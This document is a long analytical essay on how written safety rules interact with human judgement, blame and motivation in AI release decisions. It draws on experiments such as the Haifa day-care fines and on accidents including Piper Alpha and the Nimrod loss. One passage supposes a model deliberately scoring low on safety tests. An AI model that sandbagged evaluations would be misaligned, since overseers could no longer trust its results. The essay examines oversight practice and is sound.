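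### What a rule adds to judgement: an example with invented numbers

Schauer compares decisions under a rule with decisions people make freely. But safety rules often work alongside judgement, because either a failed test or a worried person can stop a release. The following figures are invented and only show how rules and judgement can combine.

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. People using their own judgement catch 70% of the dangerous ones, and a rule applied mechanically catches 60%. Suppose also that people are just as likely to catch a dangerous release that the rule misses as one that it catches.

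| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangerous releases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 10 × 0.30 | 3 |
| Rule alone | 10 × 0.40 | 4 |
| Rule and judgement | 10 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Rule, with people catching only 50% | 10 × 0.50 × 0.40 | 2 |
| Rule, with people catching only 25% | 10 × 0.75 × 0.40 | 3 |
| Rule, with people no longer looking | 10 × 1.00 × 0.40 | 4 |

The rule catches fewer dangers than judgement does in this example, yet adding it cuts the expected number missed from 3 to 1.2. If the rule also makes people careless, so that they catch only a share *c* of the dangerous releases, the number missed is 10 × (1 − *c*) × 0.40, or 4 × (1 − *c*). This exceeds 3 only when *c* is below 0.25, so the company would be safer without the rule only if people's catch rate fell from 70% to below 25%. Rules could therefore make people somewhat passive without making releases more dangerous.

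The assumption of independence is optimistic, however, because the people who write the tests and those who use them may have similar training and worry about the same dangers. Under independence, people catch 70% of the four dangerous releases that the rule misses, or 2.8 on average. But if all three of the releases that people miss are among those four, they catch only one. The rule and judgement together then miss three, as many as judgement alone, and any further loss of attention to the one release that people would catch makes the combination worse than judgement alone.

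People may also become careless unevenly. Suppose they keep checking carefully for the dangers that the rule covers but stop looking for others. They would still catch six of the ten dangerous releases, but these would be the same six that the rule catches. The company would miss four, one more than if it had never adopted the rule. A manager who looked only at the overall catch rate would see a small decline, from 70% to 60%. To detect the problem, the manager would need to count separately the dangerous releases that people catch and the rule misses.

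The example leaves out false alarms among the 90 safe releases. If judgement and the rule each wrongly stopped one safe release in ten, again independently, each would stop 9, and together they would stop about 17. A company might accept that to catch more dangers, or it might get tired of the delays and start ignoring one of the checks.

### "I followed the procedure"

People who approve a dangerous release may say in their defence that they followed the procedure. Whether this is a good defence depends on the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which philosophers trace back to Aristotle. The causal condition is that the person contributed to the outcome, by acting or by failing to do something they could have done. The epistemic condition is that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result.

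A rule can affect both conditions for blame, which is separate from answerability. If the rule gives the final decision to a safety lead, the engineers contribute less directly to the outcome, although an engineer who kept quiet about a warning sign still contributed by omission. A rule can also give people good grounds to believe that a release is safe, and so excuse them for not suspecting otherwise. But it can also remove that excuse, since an engineer can hardly claim not to have known about a hazard on the checklist.

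Suppose first that the rule was reasonable. Competent people chose the tests, the safety lead made sure that every test was run properly, nothing looked odd, and the model later caused harm that nobody had foreseen. The safety lead contributed to the harm by approving the release, but did not know of the danger or have any reason to suspect it, so having followed the rule is a good defence. A company that adopts a procedure because it leads to six mistakes in a thousand instead of ten has accepted that careful people will be following it when those six happen. It would be unfair to blame those people for the mistakes, though whoever chose the procedure can reasonably be asked why they accepted that error rate.

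The defence looks much weaker if the safety lead knew that the rule did not fit the case. Suppose she had read the engineer's note about the "audit" folder and understood that the test results meant little if the model was scoring low on purpose, but signed anyway because the model had crossed no threshold. She then meets both conditions for responsibility. She also cannot appeal to Raz and say that the rule excluded her worry, because the procedure allowed her to approve the release but did not require it.

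Someone who follows a rule knowing it does not fit the case is less blameworthy when the rule forbids something. Schauer discusses a police officer who has good reason to think an unauthorised wiretap would put a dangerous criminal in prison. He allows that the wiretap might be the morally best choice, but he is reluctant to let the officer rewrite the rule. Likewise, a manager who thinks a threshold is holding back a harmless model can obey it with a fairly clear conscience and ask for an amendment. This excuse weakens as the harm from obeying grows.

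It may be impossible to remove this conflict. Sherwin, in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, quotes the legal theorist Larry Alexander's remark that there is an "always-possible gap" between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. Schauer concludes that it can be right for someone to break a rule and also right for the rule's designer to deter them. He considers punishing only the departures that turn out to be mistaken, but punishing those severely, so that people depart from the rule only when they are very sure. This might work well for a manager tempted to release a model above the threshold, but it would be a bad way to treat an engineer who asks for a delay, because early warnings are often little more than hunches.

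In the remaining case, the safety lead helped to write the rule. When she says "I followed the procedure", she is partly saying that she followed her own earlier judgement. She has also contributed to the harm twice, by drafting the rule and by applying it. She may still be blameless if she drafted it carefully and learned nothing later that should have changed her mind. But she probably knows its weak points better than anyone, such as the hazard the team left out for lack of time, so she will find it harder to say she had no reason for doubt. If a committee wrote the rule, each member can blame the others, but each also had a chance to object.

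Frontier AI companies write the frameworks they follow and can amend them. Schauer argues that rules have little or no role where one decision-maker both makes and applies them, because whoever can revise a rule at will is not really constrained by it. But rules that people make for themselves may be more useful than this suggests. Moore mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would decide badly once he heard the Sirens. A company might set a threshold a year before a launch for the same reason, although this helps only if the threshold is hard to change in the week of the launch.

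### Deciding to rely on a rule

Two engineers may be equally careful to follow a rule that requires biology tests, but for different reasons. One has decided to rely on the rule. She knows roughly who wrote the tests and why, accepts that she could not improve on them, and has some idea of what would make them unreliable. The other runs the tests because they are on the list and has never asked whether they fit. The difference matters once something goes wrong with the tests, for instance if somebody ran them on an earlier version of the model. The first engineer will see that she no longer has a reason to trust the results. The second never had one and may submit the results anyway.

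Raz's test does not distinguish between the two, because people can do better by following a rule without ever having asked whether they would. An engineer who never asks may happen to have excellent rules, but would follow poor ones just as readily. But someone who reopened the question before every test would lose most of the benefit of having a rule. It makes more sense to ask when something relevant has changed, such as when a company starts running a model as an agent for days at a time but still uses tests it designed for short conversations.

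Philosophers disagree about whether people are to blame for failing to ask a question that never occurred to them. Michael Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. An engineer who has never wondered about the tests may not have done this. George Sher disagreed in *Who Knew?* (2009), using the example of a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car and forgets about it while she deals with trouble at her children's school. She never chose to neglect the dog, yet most people would hold her responsible.

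If Zimmerman is right, a company could train its staff so thoroughly to follow procedures that hardly any of them would be to blame when a procedure failed. The blame would then lie mainly with any managers who knowingly discouraged questions. On Sher's view, the staff would still be responsible for what they could have been expected to notice, even if nobody had encouraged them to look.

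## What do experiments show about rules, controls and people's own motives?

Hart, Raz and Schauer explain what it means to follow a rule and when doing so makes sense. Economists and psychologists have used experiments to study a separate question, whether people's motives change when somebody introduces a rule. They add a fine, a minimum requirement or an order to a situation and compare what people do with and without it. In some experiments, people's own motive to behave well weakened, which is called crowding out. In others, a rule made people more cooperative even though breaking it cost them very little.

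### Fines for late parents

The best-known example of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if parents were late, a teacher had to stay with their child. The contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at all ten centres for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from their data.

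| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled during the fine, and parents did not become more punctual once it ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the usual explanation, which is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and crowded out their own reasons for being on time. In this account, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, but once they were paying for it, they used as much as they found convenient.

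Gneezy and Rustichini proposed this explanation, but they also offered a second one and concluded that they could not tell from their data which was right. According to the second, parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often. The manager might even have excluded their child. Once she announced a small fine, they could infer that she was unlikely to do anything worse. This would mean that parents had been punctual more out of caution than consideration, and that the fine removed their reason for caution. It would also explain why they kept arriving late after the fine ended, since they still knew how lenient the manager was. The explanation based on favours needs the extra assumption that people who have come to see something as a service will still see it that way when it is free.

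The difference matters for safety law because any explicit fine carries some risk if penalties weaken conscience, whereas the problem is small fines if people simply learn how little they have to fear. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face most of the duties in SB 53. An executive who had expected much worse might find that reassuring, although an accident could also bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

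The Haifa result also depended on how the centres designed the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. A French city later fined parents who were late to its municipal day-care centres, and after a year lateness had fallen, the opposite of the Haifa result. The city had included parents in a working group and had justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The two cases differed in so many ways that one can't tell which difference made the fine work. But parents in the French city had good reason to think that lateness was still wrong and that they could face worse than a fine.

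### From an ethical decision to a business one

The prospect of a fine may change how people think about a decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In two of their three studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of surveillance and penalties than under no system at all. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that the penalties led people to ask whether not cooperating was worth the cost, rather than whether it was acceptable.

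In a later paper, *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest that people facing such choices ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" The answer depends on what kind of situation they think it is. Suppose a product manager has to decide whether to release a model with an unexplained test score. If she sees this as a question about safety, she might think about what a responsible company would do. If she has just come from a meeting about possible fines, she might compare the expected fine with the cost of a two-week delay, and a small fine would then favour release.

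This differs from putting a price on wrongdoing, because the manager may not think the fine buys her permission. She may never ask whether she needs it. The change can do harm only if she would otherwise have treated the decision as an ethical one. If she was already thinking only about the launch date, a penalty at least gives her a reason to think about safety too. The finding also concerns weak penalties, and a manager who is calculating costs may well respond to a severe one.

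### Minimum requirements and distrust

Even a requirement without a fine can discourage people if they resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a game in which an agent chose how much to do for a principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one. When asked, most of those who did less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

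The requirement did not always leave the principal worse off. A minimum forces the least willing people to do more, but others may do less, so the overall effect depends on how high the minimum is and who is subject to it. As an invented example, suppose eight engineers would each spend ten hours on extra testing and two would spend none, for a total of 80 hours. If the company requires two hours from each engineer and the eight willing ones resentfully cut back to eight hours each, the total falls to 68. If the company requires nine hours from each, the total is at least 90 however much they resent it.

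Researchers who later repeated or varied the game often found that control weakened people's motivation less than in the original experiment. The effect also depended on whether people saw the control as legitimate, which could matter a good deal in AI companies. An engineer can hardly take a state law that covers every large developer as a judgement on her own honesty, but she will probably feel judged if her manager starts demanding a daily log from her team and no other.

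A penalty can also make people trust each other less, because they may attribute a colleague's good conduct to fear of punishment. If a company requires engineers to report odd results, an engineer who always does so might seem merely obedient, even if she would have seemed conscientious without the rule. That would make it harder for colleagues to learn from her example.

### Obligations that people honour when it doesn't pay

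Fines and controls often come with a statement of what people ought to do, and this statement may have an effect of its own. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They put 108 students at the University of Siena into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. Each token in the fund earned 0.3 tokens for every member of the group, so the group received 1.8 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.3.

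The sessions differed only in whether the researchers told students they were required to contribute at least 0, 4 or 16 tokens. Students could still contribute nothing. They had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked, in which case they lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for each token above it. On average, the checks added only 0.1 tokens to the return on each token contributed, bringing the total return to 0.4. A selfish student would therefore have kept everything, whatever the minimum was.

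The obligation still clearly affected how much students contributed. Part of the reason is that many people cooperate if they expect others to, and a stated minimum gives everyone a similar idea of what to expect. Galbiati and Vertova also asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. These answers also differed between the sessions, which suggests that the obligation changed how willing students were to cooperate as well as what they expected of others.

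An engineer may be willing to delay a release for another test but suspect that other teams would never do the same. If a company safety rule requires every team to run the test, she has less reason to worry that only hers will delay. She may also come to see the test as part of doing the job properly, even if nobody is likely to check.

The effect may not last. *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati, 2008) found that, over repeated rounds, obligations affected how fast contributions declined but did not stop the decline. An unexpected increase in the minimum contribution made people contribute more again for a while, whereas a reduction did not change the downward trend. A new safety framework might likewise make people more careful for some months, after which something else, such as colleagues who visibly follow the framework, would have to sustain that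 care.

Other experiments support the idea that people can treat a requirement as a norm. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* reports that in groups where some members had more to give than others, required minimums worked as norms and could raise the average contribution, especially if the better-off had to give a larger share. In research on environmental conservation, people felt guiltier about not cooperating when there were formal sanctions, and disapproved more of others who didn't cooperate. If parents in the Haifa study thought they were paying for a service, as the popular explanation holds, they should have felt less guilty, not more.

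How precise a rule is also matters. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document using either general or detailed instructions, with or without an appeal to good faith, and with or without monitoring. They expected detailed instructions with monitoring to make people more compliant but less trusting and worse at the task, and detailed instructions with an appeal to good faith to give people useful guidance and make them more committed. In this task, where people needed guidance, those with detailed instructions performed better than those with general ones.

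In both editing and safety testing, someone can follow every instruction and still do a poor job, whereas the rule in the token game asked for exactly what was good for the group. Detailed instructions help only if their writer knows what a good result looks like. A company can describe in detail how to test for known biological dangers, but not for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Who gets the blame for a delegated decision?

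Sign-off rules determine who makes a decision, and therefore whom others are likely to blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this with groups of four students. Player A could divide 20 points equally or choose an unfair split, which gave nine points each to A and B and one each to the other two. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. One of the other two players could spend a point to take up to seven points away from anyone they wished to punish.

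If A chose the unfair split directly, A lost an average of 4.27 points. If A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Many players seem to have expected this, since 56% of those in A's position delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common as players gained experience.

Delegation shifted the blame but hardly changed how often groups ended up with the unfair split. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with it if A could delegate and 38% if A could not, because more than half of the players who received the decision chose the fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher also discuss earlier experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which delegation did lead to more unfair outcomes. A company that gives release decisions to a safety lead may therefore get better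 or worse decisions, depending on whom it appoints and what it rewards, but its executives can expect less blame either way.

Another version of the game may be more relevant to written procedures, because A could delegate only to a die, not to a person. The die had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, A lost 2.98 points, well over half of the 4.64 that A lost for choosing the unfair split directly. People evidently blamed A somewhat less for leaving the choice to chance, but still held A mostly responsible. They might accept a safety procedure as a better excuse than a die, since experts can have good reasons for the procedure, though executives who adopted a careless procedure would have a weaker excuse.

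Blame can also fall on people who had no real choice. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. The person who delegated still received less punishment than one who made a selfish choice directly, and the intermediary received more. A safety lead who has to sign each release but cannot delay one may be blamed in the same way. However, Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, found that a decision-maker can't always escape punishment by using a go-between. When a spokesperson merely announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if blame could be shifted, partly because of how the spokespersons delivered the news.

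### Acting on someone else's orders

The delegation experiments measured whom other people blamed, which may not match how responsible the people involved felt. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) studied how people felt when they caused harm under orders. Pairs of female students took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press a key to earn five pence and either take the same amount from her partner or give her a painful electric shock. Another key did neither. In some trials the agent chose freely, while in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

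A tone followed each key press after a short delay, and the agent estimated the length of the delay. People tend to judge it shorter when they have acted intentionally, so researchers use the estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. The estimates averaged 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 milliseconds after orders. Estimates after orders were about the same as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the key. They were also longer when the orders were to do no harm, so the cause seems to have been receiving orders rather than hurting somebody.

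In a second experiment with 20 women, Caspar and colleagues found a similar difference and also asked participants how responsible they had felt. On average, participants rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders. The rating under orders was still higher than the 18% they gave when someone else moved their finger.

The samples were small, and in the first experiment free choice always came before orders, so practice or tiredness may have affected the estimates. Part of the effect there may also come from having nothing to decide, because agents who pressed a single key whenever they liked, with no orders and no choice of outcome, also gave longer estimates than those who chose freely between harming and not harming.

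People differ in how responsible they still feel when following orders. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, repeated the comparison with brain imaging. People with more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain, kept more of their sense of agency under orders, and their ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that this activity may be related to planning and intending an action.

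Few safety rules resemble an experimenter standing beside someone and giving them orders. An engineer who has to run forty tests still decides when to run them, how to interpret the results and whether to mention anything odd. Her position is closer to the experiment if a manager tells her to click "approve" because the model has passed. She might then feel that the release was not really her doing, even if company records name her as the approver.

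### What makes each effect more likely

The table separates five mechanisms that could explain these results. Experimenters have not tested all the conditions directly, so some are inferences from the setup of each experiment.

| Mechanism | What changes | More likely when |
|---|---|---|
| A price on wrongdoing | People treat the penalty as payment for permission | The penalty is small and fixed, and people had seen compliance as a matter of consideration |
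| A change of frame | People ask whether a breach is worth the cost | The penalty is weak, and people had seen the decision as an ethical one |
| A signal of distrust | People hold back effort they would have given freely | The minimum is low, and the people under it were already willing |
| A transfer of blame | People expect to escape blame by passing the decision on | Somebody else makes the final decision, even with little power over the outcome |
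| A statement of shared norms | People expect others to comply and feel that they should too | The requirement is clear and applies to everyone |

These mechanisms can look alike from outside but call for different remedies. Suppose a company begins fining teams for late test reports, and engineers stop mentioning odd results that the report form does not cover. If they feel distrusted, managers may be able to help by explaining the fine and listening to objections. If they think odd results are now the safety lead's problem, explanations will do little, but asking each engineer to sign for their own part of the testing might help. If they have started to weigh each task against the fine, a larger fine should make reports more punctual but would give them no reason to mention the odd results.

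The same rule can also affect people in opposite ways. A careful engineer might feel insulted by a requirement to investigate every unexplained score, while a less careful colleague might learn from it what the company expects. Whether the company gains then depends on how many of each it employs, as in the example with the ten engineers.

### How far the results apply to safety-critical work

Most of these experiments tested students who did not know each other, over an hour or so and for small sums of money. The Haifa study followed ordinary people for months, but a late parent rarely delayed a teacher by more than half an hour. Safety professionals have training, a reputation to protect and colleagues whose opinion matters to them, and they often chose the job because they care about its purpose. This could make their motives more robust than those of a student in a laboratory. But crowding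 out can only affect people who had a motive of their own, so safety professionals could also have more to lose. They also face stronger pressures, such as a launch date or a possible promotion.

The penalties also fall on different people. Parents in Haifa paid the fine themselves, whereas California fines the company, and an engineer may never learn the amount. A fine on the company could change how executives frame a decision without affecting engineers' motives. The company might also respond by adding internal controls, and engineers would then be reacting to their managers' interpretation of the law.

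Most of the experiments also compare a rule with no rule. Developers and overseers already work under contracts, company policies and professional customs, so one more requirement may change less than the first fine did in Haifa. People who have worked under a rule for years may also no longer see it as a sign of distrust or of a shared norm.

These experiments differ from AI safety work most in the initiative they required. Parents knew that they should arrive by four o'clock, and the students in Siena knew that contributing would help their group, so they only had to decide whether to do it. An engineer who sees a strange test score has to notice that it is strange and then work out what it might mean. A rule could leave her motives intact but direct her attention elsewhere, or it could weaken them slightly but teach her what to look for. Studies of surgical checklists and surveys of AI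 product managers come closer to this kind of work, although the researchers had less control over who worked under which rules.

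## What happened when other safety-critical industries wrote everything down?

Offshore oil companies, air forces and hospitals have relied on written safety procedures for decades. Accident inquiries and hospital records show how trained people worked under those procedures, sometimes in situations nobody had planned for. But many things usually changed at once, so the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate.

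### Two models of a safety rule

*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of workplace safety rules. In the first, experts decide on the safe way to do a job and impose it on the people who do it. The rules are supposed to cover everything and rarely change, and managers treat any violation as bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are routines that skilled workers develop from practice in a particular place. No routine fits every case, so competence is largely the ability to adapt routines.

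Suppose a testing team regularly skips one of its forty required tests. Under the first model, the team needs discipline or retraining. Under the second, a manager should first find out why the team skips the test, and may learn that it stopped working months ago when the company changed its servers. The first model suits work where the designers know more than the workers and mistakes are catastrophic, while the second suits work that varies widely from day to day.

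Safety researchers call the procedure "work as imagined" and what people actually do "work as done". Some gap between the two is normal and not always dangerous. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied the gap at a rule-driven organisation in Norway's oil and gas industry, cite Hale and Borys's advice to close it rather than complain about it. Hale and Borys want managers to combine the two models by keeping written rules but revising them regularly with the people who use them.

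In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a double bind in which people may stick to a procedure when they need to adapt it, or adapt it badly. Both kinds of failure happened on Piper Alpha.

### Piper Alpha: those who waited and those who did not

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, operated by Occidental. On the evening of July 6, 1988, a pump stopped working and the night crew tried to start the standby pump. They knew it was due for maintenance but thought the work had not begun. The day shift had already removed the pump's safety valve, under a separate work permit, and covered the opening with a metal plate. Liquid gas leaked from the plate and exploded at about ten o'clock. The fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

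The platform had a written permit system to prevent this kind of accident. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* explains that the procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off each permit together. But operators were busy with their own handover at the end of a shift, so maintenance staff got used to signing permits alone and leaving them in an office. Staff also filed suspended permits by trade, not location, so an operator who checked might still have missed the one for the valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they were not properly trained in it, and that nobody monitored it.

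The crew had also adapted how they used the fire pumps, and this failed too. They switched the pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, in case the intakes sucked a diver in. Crews on other platforms did this only when divers were working near the intakes. Divers worked at Piper Alpha so often that its pumps were on manual most of the time. They were on manual the night of the fire, and nobody could get through the smoke to start them.

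Most of the crew were off duty in the accommodation block when the explosion happened. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that men gathered there to wait for rescue "in accordance with their drills". The emergency plan assumed that helicopters would take most people off, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. The manager in charge appeared to be in shock and gave no order to evacuate. At least 81 men were still inside when the block slid into the sea, and they all died. All 61 survivors had made their own way to the water. Some climbed down knotted ropes and others jumped, a few from more than 50 metres up.

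Waiting or acting did not alone decide who survived. Some men left the accommodation block to look for a life raft but found every route blocked, and others drowned. The survivors may also have started out closer to a way down. But Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* quotes Cullen's conclusion that to stay in the accommodation "meant certain death".

The men followed a sensible drill, which failed because it depended on helicopters and gave them no alternative. Nobody told them to escape however they could. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that far fewer might have died in the accommodation if someone had (Hansard, 1990). The accident therefore supports both rival hypotheses about rules. People waited because they had learned to expect instructions, and an instruction might well have saved many of them.

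The neighbouring platforms are a clearer example of passivity. The crews of Tartan and Claymore could see Piper Alpha burning but continued to pump oil into a pipeline they shared with it. Tartan began shutting down its oil about forty minutes after the first explosion, and Claymore about an hour after it. Macleod and Richardson think an earlier shutdown would probably have helped, because the oil flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed a fire under its gas pipes. The crews had the means to stop production, but they lacked training for an emergency on a connected platform and, according to Human Factors 101, did not feel they had the authority to stop without instructions from shore.

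### Why Britain turned to safety cases

At the time, Britain regulated offshore safety mainly through rules that prescribed the measures operators had to take. Macleod and Richardson argue that nobody dealt with practices outside those rules, and that people become complacent if they think inspectors and rules can guarantee safety. Cullen recommended that each operator assess its own hazards and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Most of the remaining regulations would set goals for operators, although Cullen expected some detailed rules to stay. He also thought that people would be more committed to a safety system they had developed themselves.

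But prescriptive rules may not have been the main problem. Inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, and their reports were in "striking contrast" to the evidence at the inquiry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). In the parliamentary debate, the opposition's Frank Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. With so few inspectors, almost any system of regulation might have failed. Occidental also had a warning in September 1987, when a worker died on the platform in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers. A court convicted Occidental, but the company made no substantial improvements.

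### The Nimrod Review: a safety case that became paperwork

Safety cases could also become a formality. On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type dating from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before, but it did not identify this danger.

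Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review published in 2009, later described how the safety case was produced (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The ministry outsourced all of it to the original manufacturers, who took four years. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

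Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Their writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process for writing the document, but seldom whether its contents were right.

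In the Nimrod's case, complacency came before the safety case. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding of "a widespread assumption" that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. This belief turned the safety case into a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave also says that safety cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". The Nimrod's finished safety case appeared to confirm what everyone already thought, which must have made the belief harder to challenge.

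Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. So the requirement to write one gave people a chance to find the danger, and they wasted it. Without the requirement, they probably would not have had that chance.

In an earlier speech, to an oil industry conference, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry's complicated rules, committees and safety processes had diluted responsibility until it was hard to tell who was answerable for what (Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). He quoted Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer who believed that people's "sense of personal responsibility dwindles" as prescriptions multiply. Monderman had found that accidents fell on some streets after confusing signs were removed, because drivers and pedestrians paid more attention.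 This is suggestive, but it may not carry over to the Nimrod safety case, because the people who wrote it could not see the leak the way a driver can see a pedestrian. The ministry was also going through budget cuts and constant reorganisation at the time. A former senior officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, and that pressure could have produced careless work under any set of rules.

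Cullen had criticised railway safety cases for much the same faults in 2001, after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector told his inquiry that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective", and other witnesses complained of auditors who followed paper trails and never checked what happened in practice. Cullen had put safety cases at the centre of offshore regulation, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate their problems.

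Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and giving front-line crews and maintenance staff a major role in writing them. Whether safety cases in general make systems safer is still uncertain. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues were still proposing ways to find out when safety cases do what people need them to do. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the standard of practice across industries as mixed.

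### The surgical checklist: eight hospitals and a whole province

Studies of surgery can count what happened before and after a rule was introduced, which accident inquiries can't. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points in an operation. Some are basic checks, such as the patient's identity and the number of sponges, and others are prompts for the team to talk to each other. Before the first incision, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention any concerns about the patient.

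*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when hospitals across the province adopted one. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

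| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario they fell by about 8%, which could easily have been chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to a slight increase, so the checklist may have helped there, but not as much as in the first study.

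A popular explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Dr Leape of Harvard's public health school, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, was sceptical, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. There is good reason to share his doubts. Haynes and colleagues' hospitals had local project leaders, training and visits from the researchers, yet their staff carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34% before the checklist. That figure and Ontario's measure different things, but it is hard to believe that a whole province used the checklist almost perfectly. The ministry published how often hospitals said they used it, which gave them a reason to get the form completed but not necessarily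 to have the conversation.

The difference could also come from how hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight hospitals, staff adapted it to their own routines, and management had agreed to support the project. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety programme had found effects as large as Haynes and colleagues did. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also reported some special programme or training, which could have meant anything from a poster to a course. The hospitals that adopted checklists early, which were presumably keener, also did no better than the later ones.

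Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after they adopted it, partly because most of Ontario's patients went home the same day and about a fifth had eye surgery. In the four of the eight hospitals that were in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but the change was not statistically significant.

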